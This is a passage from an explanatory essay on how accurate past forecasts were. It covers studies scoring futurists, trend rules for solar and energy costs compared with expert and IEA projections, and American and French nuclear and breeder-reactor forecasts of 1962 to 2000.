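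Forecasts for the distant future did about as well as nearer ones, with about a third succeeding at ten years, at 11 to 20 years and at more than 20 years. This is surprising because, according to Kott and Perconti, the success rate in an earlier study of technology forecasts that Mullins worked on fell from about 38% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. But the 30% rule gives longer forecasts a wider window in which to succeed, six years for a ten-year forecast and 18 years for a 30-year one. Similar success rates therefore don't mean that the forecasters dated distant events as precisely as near ones.

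Forecasts about population and natural resources did best, at about 40%, followed closely by technology forecasts at 37%. Economic forecasts did by far the worst, at 18%. More than half of them came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods, so Mullins couldn't tell whether the economy itself was harder to predict.

### Why the headline figures differ

The score for the forecasts in *The Year 2000* varies with who marks them and how. Albright's panel gave the book about 45%. Mullins's team checked 32 of its forecasts and found that 12 (38%) had succeeded. The futurist Andy Hines went through the hundred innovations and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Half marks for the near misses would raise his score to about 62%.

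The three main studies made different choices at almost every step:

| | Albright | Kott and Perconti | Mullins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Eight technologists and futurists | Ten senior US Army scientists | Analysts checking published sources |
| What counted as a hit | Average rating of "good" or better | A working system anywhere, even an experimental one | The event happened close to the predicted date |
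| If it came early | Hit | Hit | Miss, if outside the window |
| Partial hits | Averaged into the rating | Partial credit | Miss |
| Baseline | None | None | Random guess, 21% |
| Headline result | About 45% | 0.76 | 36% |

Kott and Perconti's choices mostly raise the score. Under their rule, a forecast of robot scouts counts as correct if an army has bought one experimental model, even if no ordinary soldier has ever seen it. They had a good reason for this rule, since whether an army buys a weapon in quantity depends on politics and wars as well as on technology. Their judges were also Army scientists, and Perconti was the director of the Army Research Laboratory, which needs long-range forecasts to justify long-range research. The scores may still be right, but independent judges would have been more convincing.

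Under Mullins's stricter rule, only 10 of the 58 expert forecasts came true within the window, though 19 came true at some point. The events that did happen came on average about six years earlier than the experts predicted. These timing errors would matter less to a policy-maker who wanted to know whether something was coming than to one who needed the date.

A random guess is also a weaker baseline than trend extrapolation, but researchers can seldom compare lists of inventions with trends, because an item such as "human hibernation" has no past data to extrapolate. They can make this comparison for forecasts of the cost of solar power and other energy technologies, because past costs are on record.

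### Is the futurists' record "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to people who thought nobody could say anything useful about the distant future, including about advanced AI. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, to avoid picking people who were famous for being right. The firm Arb Research collected predictions from about a third of their non-fiction and scored those that looked roughly 30 years ahead or more.

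Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. On the predictions that Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky thought that Asimov looked impressive and Heinlein bad, and that the three together were mediocre but far from clueless.

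The programmer Dan Luu disagreed. According to a summary of his essay in Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, he argues that the record of futurists is "overall quite bad" and that this counts against today's long-range predictions too. Luu scored well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, giving the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others made predictions too vague to score. People who knew one field deeply did better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions about computing right. Luu admits that he picked the accurate forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison.

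Luu has two main complaints about Karnofsky's figures. Karnofsky ignored near misses, which Luu would count as misses. And Arb gave full marks to statements Luu wouldn't call predictions, such as claims that something "may well" happen or that an existing problem will become more apparent.

Addressing the first complaint changes the scores only modestly. Even if every ambiguous case and near miss counted as wrong, Asimov would fall to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%, still far above Kurzweil's 7%. The rest of the gap comes from which forecasters Arb and Luu scored and how strictly they read vague statements. Luu is right that "may well happen" shouldn't earn full marks, but his scores rest on his reading alone, and he says they aren't directly comparable with Arb's.

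Neither of them has a proper baseline, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Arb's difficulty ratings partly make up for this, since they separate obvious predictions from surprising ones. But the raters knew how history had turned out, which makes it hard to judge how strange a video phone sounded in 1964.

Karnofsky agrees with Muehlhauser that past forecasters were often overconfident. He thinks this is a separate fault from inaccuracy, and that people who are right 40% to 50% of the time about interesting questions are still useful. This is reasonable, provided the reader knows the hit rate. A minister who is told that each of ten new technologies has an even chance of arriving can spend a little on preparing for each and wait. If she is told that nine of them are nearly certain, she may spend the whole budget on one that does not arrive, such as human hibernation.

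## The cost of solar power and other energy technologies

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare this with coal, which, adjusted for inflation, cost about as much as it had in 1890, and with American nuclear electricity, which had become two or three times more expensive.

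Researchers have tested two simple rules for extending past cost trends and compared the results with what experts predicted.

### Moore's law with error bars

Intel's Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond use "Moore's law" for the more general rule that a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. The percentage differs between technologies, and for solar modules it averaged about 10% a year from 1980.

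Real prices jump about, so Farmer and Lafond add a random shock to each year:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n(t) is that year's shock, such as a shortage of silicon. Using logarithms turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. If a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, next year's expected fall starts from the higher cost. Under older versions of Moore's law, the cost would instead return to its trend line.

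To forecast τ years ahead, start from today's log cost and add the average yearly change τ times. The forecast can miss because new shocks arrive. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ years of shocks add K²τ to the expected squared error. It can also miss because the forecaster has estimated the average change from only m past years. That estimate has an expected squared error of K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

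expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a new type of battery has five years of price data, and a typical shock moves its price by about 15% (K = 0.15). The typical forecast error one year ahead is 0.15 × √1.2 = 0.16 on the log scale, or about 18% of the price. Ten years ahead it is 0.15 × √30 = 0.82, so the forecast could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With 20 years of data, that factor falls to 1.8. No amount of past data would bring it below about 1.6, because past data can't predict future shocks.

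Farmer and Lafond tested the rule on 53 technologies by hindcasting. They forecast costs from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The formula gives the expected size of each error, so they could measure errors against it and pool the results for steady and volatile technologies. Price changes tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes long-range errors larger than the simple formula suggests. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors fitted the predicted pattern well. Some trends broke, and the results include those failures.

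A forecast that gives probabilities is more useful than a single predicted price. For example, Farmer and Lafond could say that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to make. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles, a pattern now known as Wright's law.

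Suppose a firm has made 1,000 batteries, the latest costs $100, and the cost falls by 20% per doubling:

| Batteries made so far | Doublings | Cost of the latest battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | $100.00 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $80.00 |
| 4,000 | 2 | $64.00 |
| 8,000 | 3 | $51.20 |

The three doublings cut the cost by 49%, not 60%, because each 20% cut applies to a lower cost than the one before. Each doubling is also harder to achieve than the last, since the firm must make 1,000 more batteries for the first but 4,000 more for the third.

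The general formula is cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^ω. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, 2^ω must equal 0.8, so ω is about −0.32. The cost in the table's last row is then $100 × 8^(−0.32), or about $51.

Under Wright's law, how fast costs fall depends on how fast cumulative production doubles. If each doubling takes three years, the firm's cost reaches $51.20 after nine years, a fall of about 7% a year. If cumulative production doubles every year, the firm reaches that cost in three years. When cumulative production grows at a steady rate of r a year on the log scale, μ = ω × r, and Wright's law makes the same forecast as Moore's law.

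### Testing the two rules

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, beer and solar panels. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A more elaborate law that combined them fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

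Some technologies, such as beer and aluminium, were far easier to forecast than others, and these differences were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived the same kind of error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 products and technologies. The method worked reasonably well, and Wright's law again did about as well as Moore's law. But the tests used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Someone using Wright's law to forecast the cost of solar power in 2035 must first forecast how many panels the world will make.

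This is a weakness if you want to know the price in 2035 but an advantage if you want to know what the price would be if governments bought twice as many panels. Unlike Moore's law, Wright's law can give such conditional forecasts, but they are least certain when a government is planning something unusual. In Lafond and colleagues' formula, if production grows twice as fast as it did in the past, the part of the squared error that comes from estimating ω becomes four times as large.

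These tests also cover a favourable sample. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and production, which excluded products that failed early. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies stays roughly constant. The evidence supports the forecast that an established fall in cost will probably continue, but not the forecast that a new invention will get cheap because solar panels did.

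### A solar forecast for 2020

Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These forecasts exclude the cost of batteries and other storage.

The 6-cent forecast by Nagy and colleagues is for home systems. They put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two-thirds of that, so their forecast corresponds to about 4 cents for a solar farm. Comparing the 6 cents with the price of electricity from a large solar farm in 2020 would therefore make the test too easy. A like-for-like check would need the unsubsidised cost of home systems in 2020, with similar assumptions about sunshine and interest rates. Without that figure, the forecast should not be counted as right or wrong.

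The speed of the fall is easier to check. A fall from 6 cents in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030 is about 10% a year. Way and colleagues report that the investment cost of solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, so the forecast fall was probably not too fast. But Nagy and colleagues started from the long-run trend line, which was well below the latest observed cost because solar prices had risen in the years before. Their cost forecast could therefore be too low even if they were right about the speed.

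### Experts against the trend rules

Governments have usually relied on experts for cost forecasts. An expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists give probabilities for a technology's future cost, often at several levels of research funding. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared the accuracy of past surveys with that of rules that extrapolate past cost trends.

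Meng and colleagues collected expert elicitations from 2007 to 2016 and found observed costs to compare them with for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the European Union's research information service, lists these as solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. The researchers then made forecasts from various past years with four trend models, some based on time and others on how much capacity had been built. They compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

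Each forecast included a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times out of ten if the forecaster is well calibrated. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. Very wide ranges alone could produce that result, but the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies.

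But both methods were too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre with comments by Meng and her co-authors, reports that the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so even forecasts based on a correct reading of past data would have been too cautious.

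Six technologies are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since the same climate policies affected most of them. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. The researchers ran the models after the outcomes were known, although Moore's and Wright's laws are much older than the data. Meng and colleagues say their results don't show that models beat experts in all or most cases, and some of the experts' ranges contained the right answer.

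The experts' narrow ranges resemble the overconfidence that Tetlock found in political forecasts. Meng and colleagues also compared 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, and the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

It is less clear why the experts were too pessimistic about costs. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes the pessimism hypothesis, which is that specialists may underestimate the promise of their own field, though most people would expect them to exaggerate it. Specialists know every obstacle to an improvement, so they may give the obstacles too much weight. People may also be bad at imagining the combined effect of many small gains over ten years of rapidly growing production.

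Trancik and colleagues treat this as something to investigate, and it can't be true of every technology. Forecasters have been too optimistic about carbon capture, and for decades they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its members on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, its main scenarios showed annual solar panel installations growing slowly or staying nearly constant. Actual installations kept rising far above those levels. The next edition would start from the new, higher figure and again show little growth.

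In its defence, the IEA says its scenarios aren't forecasts but show what would follow from stated assumptions, for example that governments carry out the policies they have already announced and add no new ones. By the definitions used here, that makes them conditional forecasts, and it would be unfair to blame the agency for errors caused by a subsidy that a government passes after the scenarios are published.

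The defence is weaker for costs. Way and colleagues collected the IEA's past projections of solar electricity costs, using only the optimistic ones from scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. Costs still fell faster than projected, and weak policy assumptions can't explain that error.

Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, did no better. Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections from these models for the investment cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and more than $53 under every projection. The actual cost was about $20.

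The models' structure explains part of the error. Many models limited how fast solar power could grow, and many set a "floor" below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The IEA's model selects the cheapest available technologies, subject to policy, so overestimating the cost of solar leads it to project too few panels. If the model also assumes that costs fall as more panels are built, projecting too few panels then keeps the projected cost high.

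An agency can reasonably blame its assumptions for one missed projection, but if its projections miss in the same direction for a decade, readers should correct for the pattern, whatever the agency calls them. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, a study of small-scale technologies such as rooftop solar panels and heat pumps, notes that modellers who aim for the most realistic projection often miss too. How fast households adopt these technologies depends on many local factors, and the data are often limited. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a collection of cost data for energy modellers, many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

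### New and one-off technologies

Forecasters can't apply a trend rule to a technology that nobody has sold yet, because it has no trend to extend. Even with a few years of data, they have to decide what counts as experience.

Suppose firms have built 1 gigawatt of a new type of electrolyser and 9 gigawatts of an older type, and they now build 10 gigawatts more of the new type. Assume a learning rate of 20%, meaning that the cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If only production of the new type counts, the total has risen from 1 to 11 gigawatts, which is about 3.5 doublings, and the new type's cost falls by 54%. If production of both types counts, the total has risen from 10 to 20 gigawatts, which is one doubling, and the cost falls by 20%. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysis costs, finds that equally defensible assumptions of this kind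 can lead to materially different projections, and it argues that forecasters should examine them as carefully as the learning rate itself.

The rules also work badly for technologies that are built one at a time. A solar factory makes the same panel millions of times, but engineers often redesign a power station for its site and its regulator, so they have less repetition to learn from. Nuclear power's costs have stayed flat or risen, so Wright's law, which extends the existing trend, predicts little improvement. Assuming that nuclear power would follow solar's trend would give a much worse forecast.

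Even a good forecast of solar module prices doesn't give the full price of solar electricity. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar installation haven't fallen as fast as module prices.

Experts may be the only source of information on new technologies, so recent work tries to ask them questions they can answer better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component's design is and how much builders must customise it, rather than predict a cost. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings and use that range of learning rates.

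An engineer knows whether a geothermal plant's turbine is a standard product, even if she has no idea what the plant will cost in 2040. Tetlock's nuclear specialists may have had a similar advantage in judging which countries would build a bomb.

Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. Their projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap easily, and the experts presumably knew roughly how these technologies had turned out. Forecasting a technology with no record yet would be a harder test.

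Trancik and colleagues suggest a related approach for carbon capture. Scientists who study the materials that absorb carbon dioxide would forecast how much energy the process will use, and an engineering model would turn that forecast into a cost. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also proposes a hybrid form of elicitation, because earlier reviews found that many expert forecasts were inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

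### How much of the trend was policy?

Governments paid for much of the growth in solar power. In 2000, for example, Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed, above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers later built huge factories, at first largely to supply the subsidised European market. A forecaster who extended the price trend in 1999 would have been roughly right, partly because of the law Germany passed the following year.

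The two trend rules give different estimates of what solar panels would have cost without such laws. Suppose the world's cumulative production of panels doubled ten times with subsidies and would have doubled only seven times without them. If each doubling lowers the price by 20%, Wright's law implies that the subsidies roughly halved the price. Under Moore's law they made no difference, because cost depends only on time. The cost record doesn't easily show which rule is right, because production grew steadily and both rules fit the same data.

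The evidence is mixed on whether government intervention lowers the cost of energy technologies. Lafond and colleagues cite studies of technologies that improved a great deal with little growth in production, which counts against Wright's law as an explanation. They also note that cheaper products sell more, so production and cost are linked partly because lower costs raise production. Ignoring this gives subsidies too much credit. However, costs fell faster than either rule predicted while governments were strongly promoting clean energy. If policy caused the faster decline, as Meng and colleagues suspect, intervention lowered costs, perhaps by more than the extra production alone would explain.

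The subsidies probably lowered the price of solar power, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. It is clearer that the influential projections used against them, which made solar look expensive, were badly wrong. Way and colleagues write that worries about cost have held back the move away from fossil fuels.

Way and colleagues calculate that replacing fossil fuels quickly would save the world many trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even before counting the benefits to the climate. They use Wright's law, so in their calculation building faster lowers costs sooner. They admit that experience "does not directly cause costs to drop" and stands in for things that do, such as effort and research. If those things would have happened anyway, building faster would mean buying more panels while they are still expensive, and it would save less than Way and colleagues calculate.

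## The American plan for nuclear power, 1962 to 1983

American officials in the 1960s expected reactors to get cheaper as utilities built more of them, much as solar panels later did. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, made the country's nuclear weapons and developed and licensed civilian reactors. It forecast how many reactors the country would have in 1980 and 2000, calculated that they would run short of uranium, and planned a new kind of reactor to prevent the shortage.

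### The forecasts for 1980 and 2000

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission to reexamine nuclear power. Its report, *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), opens with a letter from the Commission's chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who expected nuclear power to be competitive by 1968 in regions where fuel was expensive. The Commission forecast about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980 (a large reactor provides about one gigawatt) and expected reactors to generate half of the country's electricity by 2000.

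Utilities then ordered reactors much faster than the Commission had expected. According to *Nuclear Reactions*, an article from the time in the magazine *Resources*, they announced more than 17 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity in the first nine months of 1966, compared with 5.5 in all of 1965. In 1967 the Commission raised its forecast for 1980 to between 120 and 170 gigawatts. By about 1970 the forecast for 2000 had reached 1,200 gigawatts, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 1981).

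| Date of forecast | Gigawatts in 1980 | Gigawatts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | Half of all electricity |
| 1967 | 120 to 170 | – |
| Early 1970s | About 130 | 1,200 |
| 1974 (lowest case) | – | 850 |
| 1975 (lowest case) | – | 625 |
| 1981 | – | About 200 |
| **Built** | **About 52** | **About 98** |

In 2000, reactors generated about a fifth of the country's electricity. The 1962 forecast for 1980 was much more accurate than those made five to ten years later, but partly by luck. Seaborg's staff foresaw neither the rush of orders nor the delays and cancellations that followed. The 1975 forecasters knew about the 1973 oil crisis, yet their lowest figure for 1985 was still 160 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 79 that utilities had built by then.

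### Why breeder reactors seemed urgent

American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling about every ten years. At that rate it would grow nearly eightfold between 1970 and 2000, and the Commission expected reactors to supply a rising share of the electricity.

That many reactors would need a great deal of uranium. Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Over a 30-year life, a one-gigawatt reactor of that period needed very roughly 5,500 tons of uranium oxide, so 1,200 gigawatts of reactors would need about 6.6 million tons. In 1974 the government estimated that the country could mine about 2.5 million tons at a moderate price.

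A breeder reactor avoids the shortage by using most of the other 99% of the uranium. When an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium, which can fuel a reactor. A breeder makes more of this fuel than it burns. Seaborg wrote that only breeders would "really solve the problem of adequate energy supply for future generations". Engineers would need decades to develop breeders and build many of them, so the Commission wanted to start well before uranium became scarce. In 1971 President Nixon called the breeder the country's best hope for economical clean energy and promised a working demonstration by 1980.

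The conclusion was reasonable if the demand forecast was right, but nobody had independent evidence of a uranium shortage. The forecasters had calculated the shortage from the number of reactors, and the number of reactors from electricity demand, so an error in the demand forecast would carry through to the predicted shortage.

### The demand forecast fails

In October 1973 Arab oil exporters embargoed the United States, and oil prices soared. Over the next decade American electricity growth fell to a few per cent a year. At 3% a year, demand grows by a factor of 2.4 in 30 years.

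Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, reviewed American forecasts of energy use in 2000. The government's last official forecast before the embargo was 201 exajoules, an extension of the previous two decades' growth of 3.6% a year. The country actually used 103. Craig and his co-authors also describe a forecast by the engineer Chauncey Starr, who noticed in the 1960s that the share of energy going into electricity had risen by 2.6% a year for decades. He expected the share to reach 50% by 2000, but it reached 33%. (Had his trend continued, power stations would have been using all of the country's energy by 2027.)

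The two errors multiply. Someone who relied on both forecasts would have expected power stations to need half of 201 exajoules, or about 100. They needed a third of 103, or about 34, so the combined forecast was about three times the actual figure.

For ten years Starr's trend seemed to hold. In 1981 GAO noted that electricity's share of energy use had reached a third by 1980, as forecasters had predicted, and that the Department of Energy still expected 45 to 55% in 2000. The share stayed at about a third for the next 20 years.

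The uranium estimate was also wrong. Prices rose sharply between 1974 and 1976, so mining companies searched harder. By 1980 the estimate had risen from 2.5 million tons to 3.5 million, and producers were cutting back because prices had fallen again. Forecasters then expected 200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, which would need about 1.1 million tons, so breeders were not needed to prevent a shortage.

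The boom ended before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, which people often blame for ending it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. GAO attributed the falling forecasts mainly to weaker demand, the high cost of borrowing and uncertainty about regulation.

### Clinch River

Congress approved a demonstration breeder reactor on the Clinch River in Tennessee in 1970. It was to produce about 375 megawatts, roughly a third of a large reactor's output. According to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, the first cost estimate was $400 million, and the nuclear industry agreed to pay more than half.

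President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, tried to stop the project. Plutonium can also be used in bombs, and he worried that more countries would acquire them. In his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, archived by the American Presidency Project, he called the reactor "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary". Congress kept funding it, at $15 million a month, but construction didn't start.

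By 1981 the estimated cost was $3.2 billion, and private companies were due to pay about 11% of it. Ronald Reagan's new administration supported the project, but a House committee voted 22 to 18 that May against funding it. The funding continued anyway, and in 1982 the Senate voted 49 to 48 to keep it.

GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) put the reactor's cost at $3.6 billion, compared with the $699 million that Congress had authorised. The new figure left out the plutonium fuel. The Department of Energy also claimed that electricity sales would bring in more than $8 billion of net revenue over 25 years. GAO's auditors calculated that less optimistic assumptions could cut that revenue by up to $3.6 billion.

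Opponents exaggerated the overrun. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) compared the original $400 million with a new price of $8.8 billion. The League of Conservation Voters' *1982 Scorecard Vote* (1982) used the same two numbers to attack the project, but explained that the $8.8 billion covered operating the reactor as well as building it. The rise from $699 million to $3.6 billion is a better measure, and inflation accounts for a good part of it, since consumer prices more than doubled in the same period.

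The Clinch River breeder reactor project ended when fiscal conservatives joined environmentalists in opposing it. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* names a conservative Republican, Gordon Humphrey, and three Democrats as the leaders of the Senate campaign against it. By September 1983 the government had spent $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, according to GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). Supporters proposed raising $1 billion of the remainder from private investors, but opponents replied that taxpayers would be guaranteeing the investors' money. On 26 October the Senate rejected the plan 56 to 40, ending the project.

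Carter was right that the country didn't need a breeder then. More than 40 years later, American power reactors still run on ordinary uranium fuel. Congress cancelled the Clinch River breeder, so nobody can check the forecasts of what it would have cost or earned.

The best argument for continuing the breeder programme was that breeders were insurance. GAO's auditors warned in 1981 that oil from the Persian Gulf might be cut off or that coal supplies might run into limits, and either could revive demand for reactors. They thought Congress should either build a breeder or consider ending the programme. The insurance argument depends on how likely these events were and whether other insurance would have been cheaper, not on the forecast of 1,200 gigawatts. The auditors said they had not compared breeders with alternatives such as solar panels.

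### Why the errors lasted

The Commission had a duty to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Craig and colleagues write that the demand forecast in its 1962 report was "designed to sell nuclear power plants". Seaborg also admitted in his letter that the Commission had not tried to assess how research might improve other sources of energy. A forecaster who looks for progress in only one technology will probably overestimate demand for it.

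In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its regulatory and development work to separate agencies. The forecasts fell after that, but the new development agency's 1975 forecast of 625 gigawatts was still more than six times too high.

The conflict of interest can't be the whole explanation, because people with no reactors to promote made similar mistakes. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson forecast that the country would use 168 exajoules of energy in 2000, over 60% more than it did. They had assumed roughly the right prices for oil and electricity, so an unforeseeable price shock doesn't explain the error. They misjudged how people would respond to prices. Craig and colleagues think forecasters generally underestimated how much the economy could cut its energy use by becoming more efficient.

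Extending past trends had worked well for the cost of solar panels, but it failed badly for electricity demand. One reason is that demand for a particular use of energy can reach a limit. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, and it correctly concluded that electricity growth would slow. California also passed efficiency laws based on this kind of analysis, so the forecasters' work caused some of the slowdown.

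The assumption about costs lasted partly because there was no evidence to test it. Utilities placed most of their late-1960s orders before anyone had finished a large reactor, so they were relying on estimates. Manufacturers had also sold some early plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost. Each new order then looked like proof that reactors were cheap, so the Commission raised its forecasts. Its later studies found that large power stations started in 1973, both coal and nuclear, cost roughly three times as much to build as those started in 1967.

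Estimates of breeder costs followed a similar course. In 1971 officials expected a breeder to cost about 10% more to build than an ordinary reactor, but by 1981 the Department of Energy estimated 30%, and other estimates exceeded 100%. GAO's figures implied that breeder electricity would be cheaper only if uranium became several times more expensive.

Some forecasts were lower. A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, predicted 141 exajoules in 2000 in its middle case, which was 37% too high but much closer than the forecast the government made nine years later. In the 1970s the physicist Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, published a scenario that matched the total for 2000 almost exactly.

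Craig and colleagues describe a survey of nearly 200 energy experts who graded studies from that decade. Those who favoured nuclear power and economic growth gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation and renewable energy gave it an A−. Both groups agreed that he had received a lot of attention and had been influential, but the first group didn't think his analysis was sound.

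They had some grounds for this. Lovins was describing a future he thought possible and desirable, not necessarily the most likely one. He also expected renewable sources to supply 26% of energy in 2000 (they supplied 7%) and nuclear power to supply none. Getting the total right doesn't show he understood why it would be so low. But the experts' grades closely followed their politics, which suggests that many would have been hard to persuade with any study.

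### France builds its plan

In 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, responded to the oil crisis with a plan to order 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. France built 58 reactors of one basic type, and by 2000 they generated nearly 80% of its electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, considers this the most successful expansion of a complex technology in the recent history of industrialised countries.

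The demand forecasts behind the French nuclear program were too high. In 1973 the government's advisory commission on nuclear power expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000. The actual figures were 300 and 430. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, had originally expected 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2000, supplied by 80 ordinary reactors and 20 breeders. American forecasters had overestimated demand for the same reason.

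But French officials could carry on regardless. EDF was almost the only customer and also managed construction. It chose an American design that already worked and refused to change it mid-series. Its former head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled telling engineers with clever improvements to save them for the next series. A small group of state engineers ran the ministry, EDF and the atomic energy agency, and the public had almost no say. French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 in an American sample.

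When demand fell short, the planners worked to increase it. EDF promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new French homes, and it exported about a fifth of its nuclear electricity. Engineers also adapted the reactors to run below full power when demand was low. France had still built too much capacity. By the early 1980s EDF's debt was nearly twice its annual turnover, and the government cut new orders from nine reactors to six and then to about two a year.

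The planners did better on costs, at least over short periods. In 1978 EDF projected that a reactor finished in 1985 would cost about 7,800 francs per kilowatt in 1998 money, almost exactly Grubler's estimate of the actual cost. But the planners wrongly expected larger reactors to be cheaper. Grubler estimates that the cost per kilowatt rose from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 14,500 for the last four reactors, which had a new French design. He thinks the official projections of the 1990s left out overruns that insiders must have known about.

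Grubler inferred the cost of each reactor by dividing each year's total spending among the reactors under construction, so his estimate that costs rose 3.5 times is uncertain. But France's national audit office later published costs for each plant, which roughly doubled between the first plant and the most expensive one. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes the claim that nuclear power always gets more expensive with experience, and other economists have found that French builders learned when they repeated the same model. The evidence still contradicts the planners' expectation that the programme as a whole would get cheaper.

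France fulfilled much of its nuclear plan despite forecasting demand poorly, because a single customer kept ordering reactors and could absorb the cost of the mistake. American utilities were separate companies with their own lenders and regulators, and many cancelled their orders when demand slowed.

France also built the kind of large breeder the Americans had hoped to build after Clinch River. In 1974 officials projected that the 1,200-megawatt Superphénix would cost about $400 million. By 1981 the estimate was between $2 billion and $2.6 billion. A sodium leak in 1987 led to a long shutdown, and the reactor closed for good at the end of 1996. The government abandoned the programme the following year. Superphénix is the best available evidence of what might have happened if the United States had continued its breeder programme, though it was three times the size of Clinch River and a smaller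 reactor might have had less trouble.

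## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the semiconductor roadmaps

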